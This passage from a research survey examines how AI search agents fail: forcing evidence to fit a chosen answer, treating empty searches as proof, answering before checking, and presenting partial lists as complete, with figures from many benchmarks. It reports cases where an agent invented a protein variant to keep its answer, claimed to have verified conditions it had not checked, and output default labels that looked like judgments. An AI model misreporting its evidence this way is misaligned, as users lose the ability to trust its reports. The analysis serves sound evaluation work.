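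Agents also force evidence to fit an answer they have already chosen. Another SciExplore task describes a drug for sore throats and asks for the name of its target protein, which is 604 amino acids long. A model without search gave the correct answer, prostaglandin G/H synthase 2. With search, the model soon settled on Nav1.8, a protein involved in pain. The search results then showed that Nav1.8 has about 1,956 amino acids, which should have ruled it out, but the model made up a 604-amino-acid version and kept its answer.

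The same thing happened when the agent had to identify a paper from a few clues, including that it had more than 50 references and five spectra in its sixth figure. The agent found a paper on a suitable topic and reported that it met both conditions. It justified the reference count by calling such a number "typical for this journal and topic". That is weak evidence about this particular paper, and the agent could have counted the references.

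### When an empty search shows that nothing exists

In another case that Tang and colleagues describe, the agent had to find mutations in the RNLS gene that are associated with amyloid deposits in the brain at a given level of statistical significance, then look up how common they are in the Amish population. It ran keyword searches combining the gene with the condition. When the first page of results contained no direct match, it stopped and answered that it could find no evidence in "the available scientific literature or public variant databases".

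The search was far too narrow to support that answer. The agent could have looked up the condition in a catalogue of genetic associations and checked the entries for RNLS. Failing to find something in a brief search is evidence that it doesn't exist only to the extent that the search would have found it if it did.

Probability makes this precise. Let $q$ be the probability that the item exists, as judged before the search, and $d$ the probability that the search would find it if it does. If the search comes back empty, and it never produces false matches, the probability that the item exists becomes

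$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

Suppose an item is as likely to exist as not. If a search with a 90% chance of finding it returns nothing, the probability that it exists falls to about 9%. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding it, the probability falls only to about 44%. A second, similar query may add very little evidence, because it is likely to miss the item for the same reason.

#### What the search has to cover

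*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter test for answering with a definite no. The evidence must be complete for whatever it covers, and it must cover everything the question asks about. The second condition is $S(q) \subseteq S(E)$, where $S(q)$ is the scope of the question and $S(E)$ is the scope of the evidence.

In their example, the question is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the whole conference settles this. The top 20 results of a keyword search don't, even if none contains the phrase. A complete index of the main track doesn't either, because such a paper may have been in another track.

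The researchers tested three fairly small models on 2,500 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair had the same question and facts, but only one described evidence that covered the question. With a plain prompt, the models gave a definite no in 37% to 76% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". They improved when the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but still struggled when only the type of source indicated that a list was partial, as is usually true of search results. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized that such lists were partial 22% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 16% and Gemma-4-12B 7%.

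Making a model more cautious can also make it withhold correct answers. When Qwen3.5-9B had to check its own answers, it gave an unjustified no less often (9%, down from 27% with the rule alone), but it answered "unknown" in 42% of the cases where no was correct. These models received all their evidence in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how often a larger agent with search tools would make the same mistakes. Models that check facts are prone to a similar confusion. The prompt used in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes an explicit rule because models otherwise tend to treat claims the evidence doesn't mention as refuted.

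#### Queries that the tool misunderstood

An empty result may also mean that the tool never ran the search the agent intended. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested commercial data services in *SilentProbe* and found a people-search tool that returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" but no records and no error message for "vice_president". The tool also ignored a company-size filter written as "51-200" instead of "51,200" and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no size filter.

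Twelve models then used such services for ordinary tasks. When a tool failed silently, the models noticed in 12% of cases and never corrected the query. In 41%, they told the user that no such records existed. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description, errors on the terms that had caused trouble fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Some of the researchers work for Monid, whose service gave them access to these tools, but the researchers also checked public tool descriptions from other sources.

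*SilentProbe* concerns structured databases, where the tool could in principle reject an unknown term. Web search is harder to fix this way because a search tool can't detect that it has failed, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) notes. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends that harnesses at least record whether a lookup found nothing, failed or returned outdated information, so that the agent doesn't treat all three as a negative answer.

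Taken together, this work suggests four conditions for claiming that something doesn't exist:

- The tool ran the query the agent intended. Searching for an item known to be in the source is a cheap way to check.
- The source is complete for the period, place and category in the question.
- The agent received every match, not just the first page.
- The search would have caught the item under any other name it goes by.

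The agent in the RNLS case met at most one of these. An agent that can't meet them can still tell the reader which searches it ran and that they found nothing.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests the second condition. One question asks whether anyone wrote a postmortem, a review of what went wrong, after a particular incident. An agent that answers no after searching only the ticket system loses most of the credit, even if no postmortem exists, because it never looked where the company keeps them. By default, the search counts for 70% of the score and the answer for 30%.

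Without a check like this, an agent can do well on unanswerable questions just by giving up easily. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents 25 answerable questions and 25 unanswerable ones. Salesforce's open-source agent correctly rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen's rejected 72%, but neither answered any of the answerable ones correctly. Gemini's agent rejected none of the unanswerable questions.

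### How a misread result affects later searches

In the loop described at the start, the history includes the model's own notes as well as the text from its tools. Suppose a page gives a person's birth year as 1913 and the agent writes down 1931. Its next query may include 1931, and the results will then favor people born in that year. A page about the right person may look like a mismatch. *Building Trustworthy Graph-Agentic RAG for Social Good* (2026) adds that the first result also shapes what a later verifier can see.

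The 50 questions above are half of DeepHalluBench, which Zhan and colleagues built to trace such errors through whole runs. They sort errors into four types:

- Grounding: the agent makes a claim that no retrieved source supports, or cites a source that doesn't support it.
- Noise-induced: the agent retrieves relevant evidence but neglects it.
- Intent: the agent's plan ignores a condition in the question or drifts away from it.
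- Propagation: the agent takes a step that rests on one of its own earlier errors.

The other 50 tasks call for open-ended answers. Of the 100 tasks, 75 come from existing tests, and the researchers chose the ones that caused two open-source agents the most trouble. They made the 25 impossible questions by changing a detail, such as a date, in an answerable question until no answer fit.

The six systems were Salesforce's research agent and 2025 versions of the Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok research agents. The researchers broke the recorded text of each run into single claims and planned steps, then used language models to check each one.

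| System | Claims no source supports | Claims with the wrong source | Neglect of relevant evidence (0 to 1) | Conditions ignored | Steps resting on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible |
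| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

These rates are probably higher than in normal use because the tasks were chosen for their difficulty. The rates in the last column are surprisingly low for a paper that names propagation as a main cause of failure. The length of the runs may partly explain this. In a separate sample of 20, the average run had about 155 planned steps, so a rate of 1% would mean one or two affected steps per run, and a single bad step can lead the agent to pursue the wrong candidate. The column also leaves out claims that repeat or build on an earlier false claim.

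To include those, the researchers drew a graph for each run of Gemini's, OpenAI's and Salesforce's agents, the only three that exposed enough of their work. An arrow from one error to a later one means the first appears to have led to the second. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain of errors came in the first third of the run. Salesforce's agent had fewer of these starting errors early on, and more than 40% of its errors came late.

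This is weaker evidence than it looks for the idea that early mistakes do the most damage. Early errors leave more of the run in which a related error can appear, so they would start more chains even if mistakes were spread evenly. The arrows also come largely from a model that judges whether one claim implies another, which can't distinguish an error that caused a second one from an error that the agent merely repeated. A stronger test would correct an early mistake, continue the run from that point, and compare the results, as the PHREEQC researchers did with their two setups.

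Zhan and colleagues also found that agents made less use of what they retrieved as a run went on, even though later results tended to be more relevant. They suggest that early findings crowd out later ones. Some of the decline may be harmless, since an agent that has already found its answer needs less new material. All six systems also neglected evidence that appeared in only a few passages more often than evidence that many passages repeated, even when both were highly relevant. On average, they ignored 84% of the small groups of passages and 74% of the large ones. This is more worrying than the decline, because a correction to a widely copied error would often appear in only a few passages.

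A stronger model alone may not change these habits. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and reran 20 of the tasks, the share of propagated errors that came late in the run barely fell, from 43.4% to 42.7%. Both models are now old, and 20 tasks is a small sample. One attempt to catch errors before they spread is GraphRail, the step-by-step checker in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026), which can give an agent feedback while it is still searching.

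## Answering before the decisive claim has been checked

An agent can read every result correctly and still answer too soon. In the invented vaccination example, the agent put Fenmark on the list without opening a page with that country's measles figures. In a real run, it is harder to tell whether the agent had seen enough evidence, so it helps to define "enough".

### When an answer is settled

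*DRNoise* (2026), a test of how research agents handle misleading documents, models research as a search that the agent may stop at any point. After $t$ searches, the agent has a history $H_t$, and the records in it establish a set of facts $K(H_t)$. Let $\Omega$ be all the ways the complete records could turn out, and let $g(\omega)$ be the correct answer if they turn out as $\omega$. The answers that are still possible are then

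$$\mathcal{A}(H_t) = \{\, g(\omega) : \omega \in \Omega,\ \omega \text{ agrees with } K(H_t) \,\}$$

The answer is settled when this set has exactly one member. An agent that commits to an answer before then has answered too early, even if the answer is right.

One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 30 April 2024 and delivered all three of its April shipments on time. The candidates are Palisade Coatings, Rook Machining and a third company, called Supplier C here. Suppose the agent sees the following, in this order:

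| What the agent sees | Answers still possible |
|---|---|
| The question and the three candidates | Palisade, Rook, Supplier C |
| A summary that names Rook as the answer | Palisade, Rook, Supplier C |
| Palisade's certificate, which is current | Palisade, Rook, Supplier C |
| Supplier C's certificate, which has expired | Palisade, Rook |
| A Rook shipment due at 11:30 that arrived at 12:06 | Palisade |

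Any answer before the last row is premature. The summary doesn't rule anyone out, because it is only a claim about the records. Palisade's certificate doesn't rule anyone out either, although an agent that already favored Palisade might take it as confirmation.

Ruling out a wrong answer can take less evidence than establishing the right one. If the agent had found the late Rook shipment before Supplier C's certificate, it would have known that the summary was wrong, but not which of the other two suppliers was right.

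In this example the agent never checks Palisade's deliveries. *FORT-Searcher* (2026), a method for generating training questions, includes the general rule that an agent can skip some conditions if the others already identify the answer. The rule only works if exactly one supplier qualifies and the list of candidates is complete. It is weaker than the standard of support given earlier, which requires evidence for every condition. It also doesn't apply to list questions, where ruling out one country doesn't show whether the next one qualifies.

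An agent that tends to stop early will often miss decisive evidence that it could have found. Suppose it needs $m$ more pieces of evidence to refute a false claim. Before each search it stops with probability $s$, and each search it does run turns up one piece with probability $p$. With no limit on the number of searches, the probability that it gets all $m$ pieces before stopping is

$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s+(1-s)\,p}\right)^m$$

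With $s = 0.2$, $p = 0.5$ and $m = 4$, this is about 20%. A bigger search budget would not help, because the agent itself ends the other 80% of runs. These values are illustrative, and $s$ and $p$ are not estimates from any real agent.

### What one false summary does

Each of the 100 tasks in *DRNoise* has two chains of business records, such as vendor directories, certificates and delivery logs. Either chain leads to the correct answer, but no single record states it. The researchers mixed these records into the BrowseComp-Plus document collection and had agents search it. They then added one document per task that states a wrong answer outright, and ran the agents again.

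| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

(Averages of three runs. The last column covers only the tasks that the model solved without the false document.)

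GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. It retrieved at least one true record in every run, but a whole chain in only 16 of 100 runs, down from 45. Retrieving a whole chain is a rough proxy for having enough evidence to establish the answer, because GPT-5.4 often answered correctly without one. In the run that the researchers analyzed without the false document, it got 81 tasks right, at least 36 of them without a complete chain. It may have combined records from both chains, worked by elimination, or guessed.

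An agent can stop searching too early, but it can also fail after retrieving all the evidence it needs. In one of three failed runs that the researchers read closely, GPT-5.4 searched twice, got the same five documents both times, and answered while two code names were still possible. In the supplier task above, it searched nine times and retrieved everything it needed to settle on Palisade. It still answered Rook, even though two of the searches had returned the record of Rook's late shipment.

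To find out how much depended on gathering the evidence, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once, so it didn't have to search. It solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it. The model can therefore usually resolve the conflict when it has all the records.

An instruction to verify the answer and keep searching raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. A more specific instruction, to check any summary that states an answer against the underlying records, raised it to 67, but this amounts to warning the agent about this kind of error in advance. GPT-5.4 often accepted the false answer even from a source with little apparent authority. It switched to that answer in 54% of cases when it came from a hesitant, anonymous forum post, compared with 84% for a trade publication and 83% for an official audit. Relying on an unverified source is therefore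 one root cause of early answers.

These percentages don't predict error rates on the open web, because the page in this experiment was always wrong. On the open web, a page that answers a question directly is often right, so an agent that trusts such pages will usually do well. The experiment does show that these agents did little to check whether the page was right, even when the records they needed were a few searches away.

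### Committing on partial evidence

The wrong answer can also come from the model itself, which often has a guess before it has read anything. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested four open models on BrowseComp-Plus. Each model first answered all 830 questions from memory. Where it was wrong, the researchers kept the wrong answer and asked the question again with different evidence. This left 1,843 combinations of model and question, covering 709 different questions.

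The models had no search tools in this part of the study. They received one of four amounts of evidence:

- None: the question alone.
- Neutral: passages on a related topic from documents that are not evidence for the answer.
- Partial: passages from evidence documents that don't contain the answer.
- Complete: passages from all the evidence documents, including the one with the answer.

The researchers combined these with four versions of the conversation, one without the earlier wrong answer and three with it, which produced 26,665 test conditions. They counted a response as committed if it gave a definite answer, right or wrong.

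| Model | Committed, neutral evidence | Committed, partial evidence | Committed, complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 41.8% | 57.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 44.1% | 63.1% | 97.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.0% | 77.8% | 97.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

Nemotron answered almost every time, so a definite answer from it does not show whether it had the evidence. The other three models answered less often when they had less evidence, but partial evidence still made them 11 to 19 points more likely to give a definite answer than neutral passages did.

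At least four in five of the answers that the models gave on partial evidence were wrong, based on a calculation from the reported totals. This rate is higher than it would be on a random sample, because each model had already failed to answer these questions from memory. Some of the answers may have been reasonable, since a passage can imply an answer without containing it, but most were not.

Agents that can search show the same tendency. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues tested them on 200 questions, such as who a certain footballer's father is, that give no hints about where to look. When the evidence was missing, strong systems usually guessed instead of abstaining.

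#### The pull of an earlier answer

In three of the four versions of the conversation, the model's earlier wrong answer appeared before the evidence. It was presented as the model's hedged guess, the model's confident answer, or a claim by a user who was certain and wanted confirmation. The next table shows how often a committed answer repeated that wrong answer, pooled across the four models.

| How the wrong answer appeared | Neutral evidence | Partial evidence | Complete evidence |
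|---|---|---|---|
| Model's hedged guess | 58.6% | 29.5% | 2.7% |
| Model's confident answer | 81.8% | 53.2% | 9.2% |
| User's insistence | 83.2% | 57.7% | 16.2% |

With partial evidence, changing "My best guess is" to "The answer is" raised the share of answers the models repeated from 29.5% to 53.2%. The passages were the same with either wording, so the change gave the models no new reason to believe the answer. The models would have repeated some of these answers anyway, since they were the models' own first guesses.

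A confident statement can also lead a model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have declined to answer. Gemma declined to answer 383 questions when it received neutral passages and no earlier answer. When its own wrong answer was stated confidently, it still declined 190 of these questions, but it repeated the wrong answer to 160 and gave a different wrong answer to 31.

Complete evidence mostly removed the effect. For Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss, a confident earlier answer lowered accuracy by at most two points. Nemotron's accuracy, however, fell by 16.1 points after its own confident answer and by 32.9 points when a user insisted. When a user insisted, gpt-oss also lost 12.6 points, but it more often declined to answer than agreed with the user.

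An early guess therefore seems to do the most harm while the decisive evidence is still missing, as it is for most of a retrieval agent's run. An agent that writes "this is probably X" in its notes may well be swayed by that guess in a similar way, but this is an extrapolation, because the wrong answers here were part of the conversation, not the model's private reasoning.

#### Decisive pages that agents left unopened

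Pagadala and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool. Each search listed five pages with 500-character previews, and the agent had 20 rounds to search or open pages. In one version, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of results. The agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs, depending on the model and on whether the earlier wrong answer was in the conversation. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

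In another version, the researchers skipped searching and opening and put the decisive passage in the agent's instructions. This raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 (95% interval 35.4 to 66.0) and by 22.4 points for Nemotron (7.7 to 40.0), compared with a neutral passage delivered the same way. Only the passage differed, so this is good evidence that many of the failures happened because the agent never had the text it needed. But the study covered only 25 or 26 questions per model, and language models helped to choose and review the passages.

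Returning more results per search had much less effect. In a larger set of runs on 100 questions, increasing the results from five to 20 raised the share of answer pages found by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points (−5.0 to 6.0).

Nemotron gained less from the delivered passage because it often failed to answer. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but used all 20 rounds searching and returned nothing, even when asked for a final answer. When it did give a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26. Without tools, it had committed to an answer in about 99% of cases, so a model's readiness to answer in one setup is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Its thinking mode was also off for these runs, which may have contributed to the failures to answer.

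### Searching, or confirming a guess

If a model already has a guess at the answer, it may use search only to confirm that guess. *LiveBrowseComp* examined how common this is in models from May 2026 and earlier.

Without tools, the six models tested answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts. An agent that starts with the right guess can therefore appear to search well even when it doesn't.

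The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries were built on key information that came from the model itself rather than from something it had read, and in later rounds the share exceeded 60%. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

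An agent can reasonably start from a guess if it then searches for facts that would rule the guess out. It goes wrong when it looks only for support. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent linked a question's clues to the singer Bruno Mars without any evidence. The agent then kept collecting facts about Mars even after it had retrieved some that contradicted the question.

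Sang and colleagues also tested whether it matters where in a run an agent addresses the question's conditions. On BrowseComp, addressing a condition in the chain of searches that led to the answer predicted a correct answer with a score of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Mentioning a condition in any query during the run scored only 0.46. An agent may therefore search for a condition, find nothing useful, and answer as though it had checked.

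#### Removing the evidence

In one experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, so agents could still search but could not find confirmation. Average accuracy over four attempts fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models with no tools. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The researchers conclude that the agents depend on search to confirm what they already believe, and drift toward wrong answers when they don't find confirmation. That may be right, but the prompts could also explain the failures. Without tools, the models were told to commit to their best guess when uncertain. With search, they were told to cross-check evidence and give a final answer once they had enough. An agent that found no support and declined to answer would have scored zero, the same as for a wrong answer, even though declining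 was right by the standard of a settled answer. Separating the two explanations would require counting how many of the failures were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

#### Questions that memory cannot answer

The new benchmark's 335 questions avoid this difficulty. Each depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark, such as a minor film release or a software vulnerability. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

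With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the recent questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 led DeepSeek v3.2 by 68.0% to 51.4% on BrowseComp, but DeepSeek led by 37.6% to 33.9% on the recent questions.

Much of the gap probably comes from what the models already knew, rather than from recent, obscure facts being harder to find. In a test the researchers ran, people using only web search solved about the same share of each set (30% and 31%). The number of steps per question also fits this explanation. On BrowseComp, agents finished a cluster of questions after very few steps, and that cluster mostly disappeared on the recent questions.

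### Questions that have no valid answer

The definition of a settled answer assumes that the question can be answered. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 unanswerable multi-step questions. Some rest on a false premise, some ask for a fact that nobody knows, and some leave out necessary context. In the notation above, the facts that contradict a false premise rule out every possible answer. For the other two kinds, several possible answers remain however long the agent searches. The correct response is to point out the problem with the question.

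Ten models answered each question without tools and then with up to eight Wikipedia searches. The prompts did not mention that the models could decline to answer. One question was about the league of the team that Bo Jackson "currently plays for", although Jackson retired from professional sports in the 1990s. Without tools, Kimi-K2.5 pointed this out. With tools, it ran seven searches, found that Jackson was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as playing for the team, and answered the question.

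| Model | Correct refusals, no tools | Correct refusals, with search | Answered anyway, no tools | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.5% | 18.7% | 60.6% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
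| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 0.1% |

Correct refusals fell for nine of the ten models. Depending on the model, search overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of the refusals that had been correct without tools. These figures include runs that used up all eight searches and never answered, so they don't show how often search led models to answer questions they should have refused. The share of questions that a model answered when it should have refused rose for only two models, GPT-5.4 and (by half a point) Qwen3.6-35B. For Qwen3.6-27B, it fell by 21 points because the model ran out of searches on more than half of the questions. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out, so most of its lost refusals must have become answers, as in the Bo Jackson case.

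The models did worse when the flaw came early or in the middle of the question. GPT-5.4 refused correctly 38.5% of the time when the flaw was in the last step, but 7.8% when it was in the middle. A later step apparently gives the agent something to work on, which may distract it from the step that failed.

False premises were the easiest flaw to catch, probably because a document can contradict them directly. Missing context was the hardest, and no model correctly refused more than 11.6% of the questions with this flaw, since search tends to turn up a plausible way to fill the gap.

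Sometimes the agent had the contradicting evidence almost immediately. GPT-5.4 was asked for the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. Its first search returned enough to show that the question made no sense for Isaac Newton, but the model produced about 15,000 more tokens and gave the release date of a song by Olivia Newton-John.

When the models did refuse, they gave the right reason between 85% and 98% of the time. Evidently they could explain the flaw but had trouble deciding to refuse. The exact rates are less certain than this pattern, because a person who checked 89 of the questions found nine of them faulty, and the language model that graded the responses agreed with a human reviewer 87% of the time.

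### Checking without end

An agent can also err by never settling on an answer. In *HopRefusalBench*, this was more common on longer questions: Kimi-K2.6 ran out of searches on 15.5% of two-step questions and 63.3% of five-step ones. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models search repeatedly, at considerable cost, on questions that no search can answer.

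In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined why agents keep searching. They gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes failed and returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. The agents whose judgments they recorded identified these results as useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions. For the rest, they kept searching until they had used all eight of their actions.

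Telling the agents about the limit changed when they stopped but not why. The smaller models then mostly answered on their last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16 actions, these models answered on the sixteenth and did no better.

Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them by choice. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right, or 40%. This doesn't make a strong case for answering sooner, because the tool had returned nothing relevant, so the answers came from memory, and the other 60% were wrong. The test also counted a missing answer as a failure, so a wrong guess scored no worse than no answer.

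Outside a test, guessing has a cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. If the agent is right with probability $p$, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, giving it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about two thirds as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true for a trivia question, but it probably isn't for someone choosing countries for a vaccination study, who would build the study on the wrong ones. If the agent labels its answer as a guess, the reader can check it before using it, so a mistake does less harm.

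An agent's own sense that it has searched enough is little help in deciding when to stop. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, the agents often said they had searched enough, both in successful runs and in failed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hard tasks, and every time it had stopped on the first of 88 pages of products. The evidence found so far is a better signal, and some systems base their stopping rule on it. By default, *HALT* (2026) ends a search only when retrieved text matches every claim that the answer needs.

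A rule like that still needs a fallback for when the agent can't find the evidence. In that case, the agent can report what it has established and what is missing. For example, if it has ruled out Supplier C and then runs out of searches, it can say that Palisade and Rook both remain possible and that it found no delivery records for Rook, so the reader knows which record to look for.

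## Ending a list search early and presenting the list as complete

The records settled the supplier question by ruling out two of the three candidates. Evidence rarely settles a request for a list. If $k$ candidates remain unchecked, each may or may not belong, so $2^k$ different lists still fit the evidence, or 1,024 lists for ten candidates. The list is settled only when $k$ is zero, and on the open web the agent doesn't know $k$.

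Unless the agent has a complete source or can check every item in a closed collection, it has to guess how many items it hasn't found. Several searches in a row can turn up nothing new even when items are missing, since similar searches tend to miss the same ones.

Models also list too few items even when the task requires no retrieval. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older open models on program files containing one to nine security flaws. In C files with one flaw, Llama-3.3-70B found it 94% of the time. In those with nine, it found only 46% of the flaws, although nearly everything it listed was right. The paper describes this as giving up after a few finds. Failed retrieval can't explain the drop, though files with many flaws may also be harder for other reasons.

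### Ten collections with known answers

Measuring completeness requires a collection in which every document is labeled. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) built ten such collections from existing datasets in fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The smallest has 4,676 clinical notes, and the largest has 290,956 statements, each paired with a passage. The tasks include finding every statement that its passage contradicts, every program that an online judge rejected, and every paper that reports a given drug reaction. The items to be found make up 3.7% to 8.4% of each collection.

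GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code. Each agent ran once on each of ten random halves of every collection, for 100 runs per agent. The agents could write and run programs but had no internet access, and they had to save their list to a file.

The researchers also tested whether each agent could recognize targets by giving it 100 documents per task, half of them targets. The agents had F1 scores of about 93% to 94%, but when they had to search the half collections, the best score was 64.4%.

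| Agent | F1, 100 documents | F1, search | Precision, search | Recall, search | Cost of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.9% | 56.4% | 64.9% | 62.8% | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.9% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 69.6% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 60.9% | 81.9% | $317 |

The drop in precision overstates how much worse the agents became, because rare targets lower precision even when an agent judges each document equally well. The labels also contain mistakes. When GPT-6.2-Sol reviewed 1,000 of the agents' answers that had been labeled false positives, it judged that 58.5% were correct. Recall is a better comparison because rarity doesn't affect it directly. It was about 93% for all three agents on the small samples.

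Recall also depended on the size of the collection, at least for the Codex agents. When the agents searched all of each collection instead of a tenth of it, average recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% for GPT-6.1-Sol and from 84.3% to 53.1% for GPT-6-Astra. For Opus 5.5, it fell from 84.2% to 81.2%. The labels were the same at every size, so labeling mistakes probably don't explain the difference. Much of it comes from how the agents searched.

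### Searching by written rules

The Codex agents mostly searched by writing programs. In one run on all 290,956 statements, GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 of them and wrote rules to detect signs of a contradiction, such as negations, conflicting numbers and incompatible actions. It applied the rules to the whole collection, looked at samples of the matches, and adjusted the rules over several rounds. Its final list had 3,260 statements, of which 2,057 were correct. The collection contained 11,638 statements that belonged on the list, so recall was about 18%.

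To find out how much the model had read, Zhang and colleagues searched the tool outputs for five-word sequences that occur in only one document. They counted a document as never shown if none of its sequences appeared. In this run, the model was never shown 287,809 documents (98.9%). Rules can still find answers in unread text, and 1,523 of the 2,057 correct answers came from documents the model had never seen. But the agent missed any answer in an unread document that the rules didn't catch. Across the Codex runs on this task and two legal ones, between 84% and 98% of the missed answers were never shown to the model.

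The agent did not read more when the collection was larger. GPT-6.1-Sol saw most of the text in each of 4,510 documents when the collection held a quarter of the statements, but in only 1,338 when it held all of them.

The agent checked only a sample of the documents its rules had matched, so it could find documents that didn't belong on the list but not answers the rules had missed. To find those, it would have needed to sample the documents its rules had rejected. About 3.3% of those were answers, so a random sample of 500 would have contained about 17. Even if the model had recognized only 84% of them, its recall on the small sample, it would have found about 14. That would imply roughly 8,000 missed answers, more than twice the length of the list it submitted.

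Rules failed in other ways on other tasks. To find programs that the online judge had rejected, GPT-6.1-Sol ran each program on the examples published with the problem. Of the 305 rejected programs, 221 passed every example and failed only on the judge's hidden tests, and the agent missed 197 of these. The researchers had made the shortcut less useful by removing many programs that failed their examples, because they considered those programs too easy. Still, the agent treated passing a few examples as nearly decisive evidence that a program was correct, when it is only partial evidence.

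In a task about refuted claims, GPT-6-Astra checked each claim for words that were missing from the evidence. One false claim passed this check because it swapped two reviewers' ratings, and both numbers appeared in the evidence. The agent's final program then labeled every claim without a recorded verdict as not refuted and gave it a confidence score. The score was 0.9 if all of the claim's words appeared in the evidence, even if the model had never seen the claim. Someone reading the output file could easily mistake these defaults for the model's judgments.

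### Reading through sub-agents

Opus 5.5 usually had sub-agents read the documents. Sub-agents are separate model sessions with their own instructions, and Opus divided the work among them in 99 of its 100 runs, with a median of 56.5 per run. To save money, the researchers limited the sub-agents to Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Opus split the full set of statements into 179 batches, and the sub-agents labeled every statement. Recall was 79.7%, compared with 17.7% for GPT-6.1-Sol's rules.

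On the programming task, Opus ran the published examples too, but it told the sub-agents that passing them was no evidence that a program was correct. It found 214 of the 221 programs that passed every example.

Reading more did not always help, as the averages from the half-size collections show.

| Task | Mostly shown, GPT-6.1-Sol | Mostly shown, Opus 5.5 | Recall, GPT-6.1-Sol | Recall, Opus 5.5 |
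|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted statements | 2.5% | 91% | 20.3% | 75.4% |
| Refuted claims | 11% | 97% | 55.3% | 85.8% |
| Rejected programs | 6.0% | 96% | 65.1% | 95.6% |
| Wrong summaries of court rulings | 2.8% | 81% | 24.0% | 34.2% |
| Passages citing a given case | 0.2% | 5.7% | 51.7% | 77.2% |
| Papers reporting a drug reaction | 0.1% | 1.9% | 74.6% | 78.1% |

(For Opus 5.5, text shown to a sub-agent counts as shown.)

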